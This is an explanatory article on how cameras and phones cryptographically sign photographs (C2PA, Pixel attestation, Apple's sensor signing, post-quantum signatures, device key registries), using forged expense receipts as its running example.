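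Canon and Nikon did little in public. ElcomSoft's spokeswoman told Computerworld that a senior technical manager at Canon had acknowledged the report, but Sklyarov wrote in his slides the following March that Canon had still not responded. In an undated notice, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, Canon warned that three verification kits could wrongly pass retouched images as authentic, and gave a support telephone number but no fix. According to Katalov, Nikon sent a standard reply telling ElcomSoft to contact its dealer.

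Katalov notes that to fix the flaw properly, Nikon would have had to redesign the key storage, generate a new key and revoke the old one through its verification software. Because the cameras shared a key, revoking it would also have made the software reject every honest owner's genuine photographs. Friedman had recommended a separate key for each camera in 1993, so Nikon could have avoided this mistake. With separate keys, the weak storage would have done far less damage.

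### When the key stays put but signs a forgery

Sklyarov advised Canon to have future cameras calculate signatures in a chip that never exposes the key. He also advised Canon to prevent the cameras from running anyone else's code, because such code could use the chip to sign forged images without copying the key.

In 2025, a user known as Horshack got Nikon's Z6III to sign pictures it had not taken, including an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, without cracking its cryptography, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The fault was in the firmware, the camera's built-in software, which every Z6III with that version shared. Nikon says that owners request a certificate online and load it onto their own camera, unlike in the 2011 arrangement, but these individual certificates could not contain the fault. Digital Camera World's *Nikon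 revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon declared every certificate issued since the launch invalid.

For the phone maker, misuse of a key inside the device is still less serious than theft of the key. A thief can copy a stolen key, sell it and use it anywhere, and no software update can undo the theft. Misuse requires a working device, and an update can fix the flaw on every phone that installs it. But an employee who wants one false receipt for 184 euros needs only one signature, so an employer may not care whether the key was stolen or misused. Using a separate key for each photograph does not prevent this misuse either, because the compromised phone would sign each forgery with a new key that has a valid certificate.

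For document fraud, the sensor's greater control over what gets signed probably matters more than hardening the chip further. Extracting a key from a Titan M2 would cost far too much to be worthwhile for expense fraud, but taking over a phone that has missed a year of security updates might be affordable.

### How long a signature stays sound

An attacker can obtain a private key without touching the phone by calculating it from the public key. In the small RSA example with n = 33 and e = 3, anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20. The private key d is then a number for which 3 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, such as 7 (3 × 7 = 21). With a real key, only the size of n prevents this calculation, however secure the chip is.

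C2PA allows three kinds of signature. Docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, the documentation of a C2PA programming library, lists seven variants:

- ECDSA with the hash functions SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512;
- RSA, in a form called RSASSA-PSS, with the same three choices;
- Ed25519.

ECDSA and Ed25519 use elliptic curves. Their public key is a point on a curve, computed by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. A forger would have to work out that number. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, dated 5 January 2026, lists the same families for certificates and requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. Nikon's old system used 1,024-bit RSA keys and the older hash function SHA-1, so it would fall short of today's minimum even with perfect key storage.

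A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both the RSA and elliptic-curve problems. Post-quantum algorithms rely on other mathematics that should resist such a machine, but version 2.3 includes none in its certificate rules. The delay extends beyond cameras. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, summarises a finding by the US research organisation MITRE that products already ship with post-quantum key exchange, which protects data in transit, but that signatures lag behind, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031.

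Apple has moved sooner. The final signature on a reference image combines RSA-3072, which has a 3,072-bit key, with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a post-quantum algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024. If the verifier insists that both parts are valid,

valid = Verify(RSA) and Verify(ML-DSA)

then a forger has to break both. The ML-DSA part takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 for the RSA part, which is trivial next to a photograph of several megabytes.

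The older algorithm is still useful because new ones can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using the company's AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a camera maker that had relied on HAWK alone would have had only a weakened scheme protecting its photographs.

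Researchers can still find mathematical weaknesses in established algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They do not name the affected algorithms, so a verifier cannot tell from the statement whether any of them are on C2PA's list.

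A website can replace a weak algorithm because it needs its signatures only for the length of a visit, but nobody can go back to the moment an old photograph was taken and sign it again. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2040, a forger could then make a picture with a valid signature from a 2026 phone, and the signature on a genuine 2026 picture would no longer distinguish it from the forgery. This hardly matters for the receipt, since nobody is likely to ask about the 84 euros by then, but photographs of an injury or a disputed boundary wall might still be in use.

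A trusted timestamp helps only while its own signature is sound, and C2PA's timestamp certificates have to use the same families of algorithms. The remedy is to add a new timestamp, with a stronger algorithm, before the old one fails:

new timestamp = (time, Sign(new authority key, H(photo, old signature, old timestamp, time)))

If an archive adds a post-quantum timestamp to a signed photograph in 2029, a court in 2045 can verify that the photograph and its signature existed before anyone could forge ECDSA signatures. The timestamp has to cover a new hash of the photograph itself, in case the old hash function also fails. Someone has to repeat the process whenever the latest algorithm starts to look weak. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a post-quantum timestamp would apparently have to sit outside the manifest.

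An archive that waits for news of a break may act too late. The two companies found the weaknesses over "recent months" before announcing them, and others could find weaknesses and never announce them. A fixed schedule, perhaps every few years, is safer. Signing with a strong pair of algorithms at the start, as Apple does, makes an owner who forgets the schedule less likely to lose the evidence.

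## How a device proves that it deserves a certificate

A certification authority that receives a public key over the internet cannot tell whether the matching private key is in a phone's security chip or on a forger's laptop. Friedman's camera maker could have avoided this problem by recording each public key at the factory. But a Pixel 10 makes a new key for every photograph, long after it has left the factory, so its hardware has to supply fresh proof. This proof is called attestation, signed evidence from the device's hardware about what the device is and what software it started with.

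### Explicit and implicit attestation

C2PA's guidance distinguishes two forms. In explicit attestation, the hardware signs a report on the device's state. It has a special attestation key for these reports and never uses it for ordinary signatures. To attest to a photograph, the camera app supplies the hash of the claim, and the hardware adds the state and signs both:

report = (H(claim), state, Sign(attestation key, H(H(claim), state)))

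The state might include hashes of the programs that ran during start-up and the identity of the app that asked for the report. Trusted Platform Modules, like the one in the Canon and Reuters prototype, can produce such reports.

An employer could receive such a report with the receipt, but would have to interpret it. A hash in the report might belong to the current version of Android or to one with a known security hole, and an accounts department has no way of telling which. The formats also differ between platforms. C2PA's guidance therefore allows for trust brokers, services that read the raw evidence and return a verdict such as "Trusted Camera App running on Android 11".

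In implicit attestation, the photograph carries an ordinary signature and no report. If only an approved app on an approved device can use the signing key, a valid signature implies that such an app made it. The employer just checks the signature and a certificate. But someone has to establish beforehand that access to the key is restricted, and the restriction has to hold for as long as the key is in use.

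Explicit and implicit attestation usually work together. The app creates a key pair and gets the hardware to sign an explicit report about the new public key. A certification authority examines the report and certifies the key, which then serves for implicit attestation. C2PA describes this procedure but leaves the details to each platform.

On Android, the report comes from Key Attestation, a feature introduced in Android 7.0. Before that, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, a remote server could not reliably tell whether a key was kept in hardware.

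### Enrolling a Pixel 10

Each device leaves the factory with a unique secret, from which its hardware derives a key pair, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper on identity wallets that use the same Android mechanism. Google's server recognises the public key because either the manufacturer registered it or a certificate authenticates it. A laptop program that imitates a phone has no such key, so the server can reject it.

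Each time the phone starts, a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) builds up an identity for the software. A phone starts in stages, with each program loading the next. Before a new program runs, the previous stage computes its hash and mixes it with a secret:

s₁ = F(s₀, H(program 1)), s₂ = F(s₁, H(program 2))

Here s₀ is the device secret and F is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Program 1 receives s₁ but never s₀. If an attacker has changed even one bit of program 1, it receives a completely different s₁ and every later value changes too, so the altered software cannot pass as the original. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage's key, which lets a server trace the chain back to the factory.

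Another Android feature, Verified Boot, checks the signatures on the software and records the result as a colour:

- Green means that the software passed against the manufacturer's own key.
- Yellow means that it passed against a key the owner installed.
- Orange means that the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and could have changed anything.
- Red means that the check failed.

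The phone also needs attestation keys to sign its reports. The secure hardware generates them and uses the device key to sign a request for their certificates. Android forwards the request to Google's server, which checks it and returns the certificates. The phone currently has to replace the certificates every 14 days, so Google can cut off a phone it knows to be compromised by refusing to renew them.

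Google used to send secret attestation keys to manufacturers, who loaded them into phones on the production line. At least 100,000 phones shared each key, so a leak from one factory could have discredited the phones of 100,000 honest owners. Shared keys caused a similar problem at Canon and Nikon. With remote provisioning, the secret keys never leave the hardware that uses them.

The camera app can now ask for a signing key. The Titan M2 security chip creates one and signs an attestation about it. Leaving out some smaller fields:

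A = (new public key, type of hardware, app, start-up state, patch level, challenge)

attestation = (A, Sign(attestation key, H(A)))

The patch level gives the month of the latest security update, for instance 202611 for November 2026. The challenge is a value that the server can choose anew for each request, so that nobody can reuse an attestation made before the phone was compromised.

The phone sends the attestation to Google's C2PA certification authority. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* advises app makers to do the checking on a separate server, since a compromised phone could simply report that it had passed. The server should also confirm that nobody has revoked any key in the certificate chain. Together with the checks that Lynch and Hanna describe for the Pixel, this rules out a range of tricks:

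| What the server checks | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| The certificate chain leads to Google's root key | A laptop program that imitates a phone |
| The Titan M2 created the signing key | A key that the employee made elsewhere and could copy |
| The bootloader is locked and the start-up state is green | A phone that started with a modified version of Android |
| The security patches are recent | A phone with flaws that later updates have fixed |
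| The app's name and its developer's certificate match | A different app, or an altered copy of Pixel Camera, that passes AI images to the chip |

Lynch and Hanna do not say how old the patches may be before Google refuses a phone.

If every check passes, the authority issues the certificate. The phone needs a new certificate for each photograph and can sign without a connection, so it presumably keeps some in reserve. For a photograph of a dinner receipt, the authority may therefore have checked the phone well before the dinner.

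Google does not ask for a user account during this process. Its certificate authority learns that the request comes from a genuine app on a genuine phone, but not who owns the phone. The employer does not know either, so the employee could have borrowed a colleague's phone or paid a stranger to sign the picture. A company that hands out its own phones could close this gap, because Android can optionally attest to a serial number that the user cannot change. The company would need its own app for this, and its employees would lose their anonymity.

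The employer also relies on Google at nearly every step. Google designed the security chip, develops Android and the camera app, and runs both the provisioning server and the certification authority. Independent auditors examine the provisioning server under WebTrust, an audit scheme for certification authorities. Google has no reason to help anyone cheat on expenses, but a mistake in its design might go unnoticed longer than if another company issued the certificates.

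### C2PA's two assurance levels

Google checks individual phones, while C2PA runs a Conformance Program that assesses products as a whole, and publishes a list of those it accepts. The program, which C2PA describes as "risk-based, transparent and unbiased", covers products that sign files, products that check them, and certification authorities.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, describes how a camera maker applies. The maker signs a legal agreement, submits diagrams and documents, and answers questions from the program's staff. It must also complete a template from C2PA's security requirements, describing the product and the systems it depends on, how the product generates and stores keys, and how it guards against abuse.

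C2PA then gives the product a maximum assurance level, which indicates how confident others can be that its signatures reflect what its designers intended. There are currently two levels. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certification authority SSL.com, Level 1 has more flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires stricter security controls, including hardware protection. Lynch and Hanna add that Level 2 requires "verifiable, difficult-to-forge evidence" rooted in the hardware, which on the Pixel means the attestation described above. An employer therefore has less reason to assume that the key is in a chip when the certificate is Level 1 than when it is Level 2.

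The Pixel Camera app on the Pixel 10 holds Level 2. Google announced this in September 2025 and said that mobile apps could reach that level only on Android. Any Android developer can use the same tools to seek Level 2. An insurer can look up other cameras on C2PA's public list.

The issuer writes the level into each certificate, and a particular phone may receive a lower level than the maximum for its product. In principle, an insurer could accept Level 1 for a cracked windscreen and insist on Level 2 for a flooded house, if its software reads the level from the certificate.

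How reliable a level is depends on how thoroughly the product has been checked. When the program began, applicants vouched for their own products. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, attributes this to the complexity of auditing and the wish to launch quickly.

Golaszewski and colleagues found in April 2026 that certification still rested largely on self-reported compliance, and that nobody examined how a product worked or read its source code. In the abstract of their full study, they say that the program has no defined requirements. That looks too sweeping for cameras, since C2PA publishes security requirements for products that sign. In their summary, they make the fuller criticism that the program has no security requirements for products that check signatures. They studied version 0.1 of the program, which C2PA may have tightened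 since.

Self-reporting is less of a concern for the Pixel because each phone has to prove to the certification authority that its key is in the chip and that it started with genuine software, whatever Google wrote in its application. But attestation can't prove that the Pixel Camera app signs only pictures from the sensor. The hardware can confirm which app asked for the key, but the employer has to trust Google's account of what the app does. Attestation would not have exposed the fault in Nikon's Z6III, for example, because the camera was running genuine software.

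### A phone that changes after it has started

The attestation describes the device at the moment the chip created the key, but much of the description comes from checks that ran when the phone started. Someone who breaks into Android while it is running does not change those results. If three phones ask for a certificate on the same day, Google's authority sees the following:

| | Untouched phone | Phone that started with modified software | Phone taken over after start-up |
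|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |
| Start-up state | Green | Orange | Green |
| Patch level | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |

The app's identity is even weaker evidence. The Android Open Source Project describes this field as the "platform's belief" about which apps may use the key. The chip signs the field, but the operating system fills it in and also keeps apps from using each other's keys. Google concedes in its white paper that this link between key and app is "only as secure as the operating system itself".

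Implicit attestation assumes that only the approved app can use the key. But the Titan M2 depends on Android to identify which app is requesting a signature, so the assumption fails once an intruder controls Android.

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) showed that compromised Android phones could sign AI-generated images as genuine camera photographs. Buchanan concluded that C2PA on Android "is broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched".

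Buchanan writes that he told the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. The only reaction from Google that he mentions is that, on the day he published, his demonstration video on YouTube lost the label saying it was captured with a camera. He assumes that someone at Google removed the label by hand, which would do nothing about other forgeries. In fairness, Google had warned of this dependence on the app and operating system a year earlier, and C2PA's guidance acknowledges that no system is foolproof. But an insurer who sees "captured with a camera" beside a photo of a damaged car is unlikely to have read either warning.

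### What security updates can fix

Google defends against a takeover by fixing the flaw and then refusing certificates to phones that have not installed the fix. This always leaves a period in which a compromised phone can still get certificates. If a flaw becomes public on 1 November, the update arrives on 1 December, and the certification authority gives owners 30 days to install it, that period lasts 60 days. Removing the grace period would still leave 30 days, and many honest people's phones would stop producing signed photographs. Owners of phones that no longer receive updates would lose the feature permanently.

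Buchanan argues that such gaps are becoming more common because AI models help people find flaws faster than Google can distribute fixes. He also points out that governments and forensics companies collect flaws and keep them secret, so Google cannot fix them. These secret flaws matter more for political forgeries, and perhaps for large insurance claims, than for expense claims.

Flaws in the hardware are harder to remove, because the maker cannot change the chip in a phone it has already sold. A software update can sometimes stop attackers from reaching the flaw, and Buchanan saw an attack on one Samsung model stop working after an update, but he doubts that updates will help much in practice on phones already sold. If he is right, some phones will remain open to forgery no matter how diligently Google issues updates, and refusing certificates to whole models would punish their honest owners.

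Google can also try to identify the compromised phones. Because of the 14-day limit, a phone on its blacklist soon becomes unable to enrol new keys. The provisioning server records roughly how many attestation certificates each device has received in the last 30 days, and the Android Open Source Project suggests treating an enormous number as a sign of abuse. That might expose a phone used to forge pictures in bulk, but an employee who forges three receipts a month would look like any other customer.

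Each certificate covers one photograph, and Google keeps no record that ties the certificate to a user, so the company says that even it cannot link a picture to the person who took it. If an employer proved that a signed receipt was false and sent it to Google, the company presumably could not trace it to a phone either, so it would not know which phone to block.

The Pixel's signature does make cheating harder, so Buchanan's verdict is too harsh on that point. An employee with an ordinary phone still cannot get an AI receipt signed just by uploading it, and most of the cheats in AppZen's figures seem to want something quick. But once someone else has done the difficult work, cheating may take little extra effort. A valid Pixel signature is reasonable support for an 84-euro claim that already looks plausible, but an insurer should not pay for a burnt-out kitchen on that evidence alone.

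### Moving the signature to the sensor

Apple's signature at the sensor keeps an intruder in the operating system from changing the picture. It also leaves an attacker much less time between the check and the photograph, because the sensor restarts for the Reference mode, whereas the phone may have started days before the employee photographs the receipt.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a way to get some of the same protection within C2PA. An authenticated sensor sends its data along a protected hardware path to an isolated part of the main processor, which develops the picture and signs it. The manifest can include an attestation that specific, certified firmware signed the picture. The time and location also come from trusted hardware, so the ordinary operating system cannot supply false ones.

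Unlike Apple's design, this one would give the employer a finished picture straight from the phone, without a developing service in a data centre. However, the isolated area would have to run all the image processing, and a larger program is likely to contain more mistakes. The design would probably protect against most takeovers of the operating system, but because the isolated area shares a processor with Android, it would need testing against the hardware attacks that worry Buchanan.

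Two weeks before Apple announced Reference Image, Buchanan expected Apple's control over both hardware and software to give it a significant advantage, and thought forgers might photograph screens instead. That seems right, but Apple could not use an update to repair a flaw in the circuits of the iPhone 18 Pro's sensor. It would have to rely on its confidence scores and refuse pictures from suspect sensors.

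None of this helps the employee who already owns a Pixel 10, because an update cannot add a signing key to a sensor that has no storage for one.

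## Who keeps the list of genuine device keys

To tell a real phone's public key from one that a forger made on a laptop, the employer needs a record of genuine keys that somebody else keeps. Such a record is a device key registry, and its keeper has a large say in which photographs count as genuine. There are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the keeper stores | Who can read it | What the employer does | How it can fail |
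|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public directory | One public key per phone | Anyone | Looks up the phone's key | The keeper adds a forger's key |
| Certificates and a trust list | The certificates of a few authorities | Anyone | Traces the phone's certificate to a listed authority | One bad authority certifies false keys |
| Maker's private record | The factory keys of every phone | Only the maker | Checks the maker's own signature | The maker adds a false key unseen, or ends the service |
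| Public log | Every key ever added, in order | Anyone | Checks a short proof that the key is in the log | Nobody recognises a false key as false |

### A public directory

Friedman's list of camera keys was a public directory. Each entry needs only a public key and the model it belongs to. The phone sends its public key with the photograph, and the employer looks it up online or in a downloaded copy. A downloaded copy works offline and keeps the employer's lookups private, but it may not include recently made phones.

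The employer also has to know that the directory is genuine. The keeper can sign it, but then the employer needs the keeper's public key from another source, usually the maker of the checking software. All four arrangements depend on at least one key that the employer takes on trust.

An elliptic-curve public key typically takes up 64 bytes. A directory for 100 million phones would therefore need

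100,000,000 × 64 bytes = 6.4 GB

which fits on a cheap memory stick. The Pixel's method of using a new key for each photograph changes the sum. If each phone takes 2,000 photographs a year, the directory grows by

100,000,000 × 2,000 × 64 bytes = 12.8 TB a year

A single large hard disk could hold that, but the keeper would have to add about 6,300 keys every second, and an employer who wanted a current copy would have to download 35 GB a day. A post-quantum public key for ML-DSA-87, the algorithm in Apple's final signature, takes up 2,592 bytes, which would raise the two totals to 259 GB and 518 TB a year. One key per phone requires much less storage and downloading, but it lets anyone who sees two photographs tell whether they came from the same phone.

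A directory works well for a small group of phones. A company that issues 300 phones to its staff could record each public key as it hands over the phone. The list would take up 19,200 bytes, and the company would not need an outside authority to identify its own phones. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* describes a similar option within C2PA, in which signers make their own certificates and publish them on their websites. A verifier can then tell that the owner of the website signed the picture, but learns nothing certain about the device. Paquin has also designed a list format that keeps each signer's expired certificates beside the current ones, so that old signatures can still be checked. An insurer can't register its customers' phones by hand as that company could, and most customers will have bought their phones long before they make a claim.

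### Certificates and a list of authorities

C2PA's trust list holds the certificates of certification authorities, not phone keys. According to Perry and Scouten's *C2PA & CAWG* (2025), the main details of each entry are a serial number, a fingerprint of the certificate and its validity dates. The employer's software traces the phone's certificate to its issuer, then to that issuer's own issuer if necessary, until it reaches an authority on the list. Anyone can write "Google" or "Leica" into a home-made certificate, so the name proves nothing until the software has completed this chain.

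The arrangement remains practical when every photograph has its own key. Even a list of 100 authorities, at 2 kilobytes each, would take up only 200 kilobytes, so the employer could keep a copy for offline use. Nobody has to collect the 200 billion certificates that the phones use each year, because each one is attached to its photograph.

C2PA's public list of approved products also gives the file types each can handle. Perry and Scouten add that since July 2025 the certificates have carried a marker reserving them for C2PA, so a company cannot reuse its website's certificate to sign photographs.

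The authority is the weak point, because if a corrupt employee there certifies a laptop's key as belonging to a Pixel, the chain is complete and the employer's software accepts the forged receipt. Each new authority on the list gives camera makers more choice but also gives forgers another target. Website certificates have the same weakness. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, and most browsers accepted it for weeks. A trust list does not show which certificates each authority has issued, so a false one can go unnoticed until someone has reason to examine it.

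### A maker's private record

Apple's factory record links each iPhone's sensor key to its Secure Enclave key. With two 64-byte keys per phone, a record for 100 million phones would take 12.8 GB. Only Apple's servers use the record, so the employer never sees a phone's key and checks only Apple's signature.

Apple says it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer's identity. But outsiders cannot inspect the list of genuine sensors. If someone at Apple added a forger's key to the list, the forger's pictures would carry the same signature as everyone else's. The neural network might catch some of them, but Apple also runs the network.

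Apple also requires a device with macOS 27, iOS 27 or iPadOS 27 to display a reference image, so an accounts department that uses only Windows computers would have to buy an Apple device to view the receipt. C2PA's list doesn't help either. Trust Over IP quotes Scott Perry, who helped design C2PA's conformance program, as saying in May 2025 that the coalition included all the major technology companies except Apple. An employer who wants to accept photographs from both Pixels and iPhones therefore has to trust two separate systems.

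### A log that shows its own changes

A public log is a directory whose keeper can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. The usual way to build one is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash. Suppose the log contains four public keys, k₁ to k₄. The keeper hashes each key, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

a = H(k₁), b = H(k₂), c = H(k₃), d = H(k₄)

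e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

The keeper signs and publishes the root. If the employee's phone has the key k₃, the proof that it is in the log consists of d and e. The employer's software computes c from k₃, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f. If the computed root matches the published one, k₃ is in the log. To fake a proof for a key that isn't in the log, the keeper would have to find other values that produce the same root, and a good hash function makes that practically impossible.

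Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 27 levels of pairing has room for about 134 million keys, and one with 38 levels has room for about 275 billion. Using hashes of 32 bytes:

| | One key per phone | One key per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the log | 100 million | 200 billion after a year |
| Size of all the keys | 6.4 GB | 12.8 TB |
| Hashes in a proof | 27 | 38 |
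| Size of a proof | 864 bytes | 1,216 bytes |

The phone could attach the proof to the photograph, so the employer would never need to download the log. If each photograph had its own key, the log would hold two trillion keys after ten years, but a proof would still need only 41 hashes.

The tree also reveals tampering with old entries. Suppose the keeper adds four more keys, whose own small tree has the root g. The new root is

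new root = H(root, g)

Anyone who saved the old root can ask for g and repeat this calculation. If the keeper had removed or replaced k₂, the old root would fail this check. A dishonest keeper could still show the employer one tree and everyone else another, so verifiers need to compare the roots they have received. This is easy because a root is only 32 bytes long.

However, the hashes work for any key in the log, genuine or not. If the keeper adds a forger's key, the forger gets a valid proof and the employer's software accepts the receipt. The log makes the false key visible to everyone, but someone still has to notice it. If the key goes into the log on Monday and the phone's maker spots it on Friday, the forger could already have the money by Wednesday. The employer could then still find out which other receipts relied on that key.

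Browsers such as Chrome and Safari already require most website certificates to appear in public logs. This works well because a bank knows which certificates it has requested, so it can search the logs for any others in its name. With phones, usually only the maker knows which keys are real. If an outside authority keeps the log, the maker can compare it with the factory's records and find a false entry. If the maker itself keeps the log and adds a false key, outsiders see one more random-looking number among 100 million. Auditors could compare the number of keys with the number of phones produced, but one extra key would probably pass as a counting error. It would be safer if the chip supplier and the phone maker both signed each entry, because a forger would then need help from someone in each company.

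### The Birthmark Standard

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a ledger that several groups that defend or study journalism, such as the Committee to Protect Journalists, would run together, each with its own copy. Ryan distrusts registries controlled by technology companies, because the companies' commercial interests may conflict with the public's. Ryan also excludes news agencies and broadcasters, because they publish pictures and so have an interest in the results.

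The ledger stores hashes of photographs, while each maker keeps a private list of its genuine cameras. A camera's identity comes from a calibration map, which the factory makes by measuring how strongly each pixel in the sensor responds to light. To register a photograph, the system works as follows:

1. The camera hashes the pixels and encrypts its identity so that only its maker can read it. It signs the package and sends it to two servers, which different organisations run.
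2. Each server forwards the encrypted identity to the maker, but not the hash of the picture.
3. The maker looks for the camera on its private list and, if it is there, signs an approval.
4. Once the ledger's operators have matching approvals through both servers, they add a record of 153 bytes. It contains the hash of the picture, a code for how much editing it has had, and the time of registration to the nearest ten minutes or so.

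To check a picture, the employer would hash its pixels and ask any of the operators for a matching record, without an account or a fee. The record is separate from the file, so it survives when a website strips the manifest. Ryan writes that it also survives compression, which can be true only of compression that preserves every pixel exactly. If a messaging app recompresses the receipt and changes its pixels, the hash changes too, and the employer finds no record.

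A million photographs a day would add 56 GB a year to the ledger. The 100 million phones in the earlier example would add 30.6 TB a year, and every operator would have to store it. Ryan estimates that running one copy costs $100 to $150 a month, but only for the smaller load.

A ledger with ten operators is designed to withstand three dishonest ones. But even if all ten are honest, they cannot test whether a camera exists, so they would accept cameras invented by a dishonest maker. The operators also discard the approval signatures after checking them, and the permanent record does not name the maker. If a maker was later found to have approved forgeries, nobody could tell from the ledger which photographs had relied on its approval. Keeping the signatures in the record would allow a later check, but it would take up more space and reveal more about the camera.

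The promised privacy also looks weaker than Ryan suggests. The maker does not receive the picture's hash, but it signs a hash of the camera's whole record. The contents of that record later appear on the public ledger, so the maker could apparently recompute the hash and match the picture to the camera. Ryan used a program called ProVerif to prove that makers cannot do this, but the model in that proof leaves out the hash of the record.

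Ryan has built a prototype from a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small hobbyist computer) and a Sony sensor, and has run the process from taking a picture to checking it. Ryan projects from general benchmarks that the process will take under 100 milliseconds in the camera and under 500 for a check. As of February 2026, the coalition of operators did not exist, and the tests for undeclared editing still needed funding and makers willing to share their software. The prototype takes the design beyond a written proposal, but Ryan's claim that it is ready for production is too optimistic for a system with no operators and no camera maker.

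### Getting onto C2PA's list

C2PA's trust list is the most important one for cameras on sale today. For the first few years it was, in C2PA's words, "an internally maintained & unofficial list". C2PA's conformance program took over in 2025. According to Trust Over IP, C2PA's steering committee now governs the program and a task force runs it.

Any organisation that meets C2PA's published certificate policy can become a listed authority. A camera maker can instead have its product approved and then buy certificates from a listed authority such as SSL.com. C2PA's *FAQs* say that makers need not join the coalition or pay for a licence, but they must pass the evaluation and sign the agreement. Free software can produce a correctly formed manifest, but DigiCert (2026), which also sells certificates, warns that verifiers will not treat the result as trusted until the product has passed.

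Google, which makes the Pixel and issues its certificates, also sits on the steering committee, as Lynch and Hanna confirm. It therefore helps govern the program that assesses its own phone. There is no evidence that it has abused this position, and a coalition would struggle to write workable rules without device makers. But a rejected competitor would have reason to want an independent judge. The legal agreements offer some protection by providing for mediation and dispute resolution.

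Independent assessors would also help. Perry and Scouten planned to replace the applicants' own assurances with outside assessment in the second quarter of 2026 (their slide has a question mark after the date), and to increase the number of assurance levels from two to four.

### Who gets left out

Cameras from before the conformance program have certificates from authorities on an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. According to C2PA, these certificates stay valid until they expire, and pictures signed before then will always count as valid under the older rules. But verifiers may ignore the interim list, and no tool will trust a picture signed after the certificate expires.

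If a 2024 camera's certificate expires in June 2027, an insurer whose software still uses the interim list will accept a picture taken in May 2027, but nobody will accept one taken in July. The maker can make the camera's signatures acceptable again by getting it through the conformance program and supplying a new certificate, provided the camera can take the update. A maker that has moved on to newer models has little reason to do this. Without a new certificate, the owner has a working camera whose signatures nobody accepts, perhaps only three years after buying it.

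Old pictures may not remain valid as reliably as C2PA promises. Golaszewski and colleagues tested an image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

The changeover has also been untidy for verifiers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide *Trust lists*, written after the freeze, says that the public Verify website still checked signatures against the interim list. An employer using the site could presumably see a warning about a new camera even though a properly listed authority had certified it.

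Fixed costs are the main difficulty for small makers. C2PA lets certificate authorities set their own prices, and Trust Over IP mentions a planned fee for the program itself. Suppose the documents, evaluation and certificates cost a maker 50,000 euros. That is 5 cents per camera for a company that sells a million, but 50 euros per camera for one that sells a thousand. Ryan suggests that small makers share a service. In one example, three makers producing 500, 300 and 200 cameras a year put them into a common pool of 1,000, which also makes each camera harder to identify. A commercial company, Birthmark Systems LLC, would operate the pool, so small makers would again depend on the kind of business Ryan wants to avoid.

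Independent versions of Android face a different obstacle. Before issuing a certificate, Google's authority checks that the phone has started a Play Protect certified version of Android, meaning one that Google has approved. Phones running a volunteer project's version would fail this check, even if the project fixes security flaws faster than some phone makers do. Android's attestation reports which key verified the operating system, so another authority could in principle recognise the project's key and certify those phones. That authority would have to examine the project's software and take responsibility for it, probably for few paying customers. Until one does, people who choose these versions for privacy may be unable to sign photographs for an insurance claim.

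### The case for a gatekeeper

The list is restricted because a forger could otherwise add a key from their own laptop. An accounts clerk cannot judge whether a particular camera protects its private key properly, and thousands of employers should not each have to investigate hundreds of models. A central body can check each model once, set the same minimum standard for everyone, and hold makers to a signed agreement.

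*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) gives another reason, warning that signatures from poorly protected offline devices could make the whole system less reliable. If insurers paid out on a few bad signatures, they might stop trusting the good ones. The paper therefore recommends that verification tools take account of each certificate's security level, but notes that C2PA had not yet issued guidance on how to display the levels. Without that guidance, two tools might treat the same low-security picture differently.

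Grading would exclude fewer people than a simple yes or no, but it works only if the grades are accurate. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA largely relied on the makers' own claims for its grades. A list like that has many of the drawbacks of a gatekeeper without all the benefits, because the paperwork may keep out an honest small maker more reliably than a large maker's insecure product.

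Other lists can limit C2PA's power. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps its own list of verified news publishers, including the BBC and AFP. It uses certificates to confirm who a publisher is and does not judge the publisher's editorial position. An insurer could also keep its own list, accepting only some of the products on C2PA's list and adding the phones of its own damage assessors. Checking software has to consult C2PA's list to be approved, but the insurer still decides which claims to pay.

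For expenses and insurance, the best compromise seems to be a central list with outside assessment, published reasons for each refusal, and a public log of the certificates. The log could help makers spot false certificates issued in their name, and outside assessment would make it harder for the committee to favour its own members.

### A dishonest or coerced registrar

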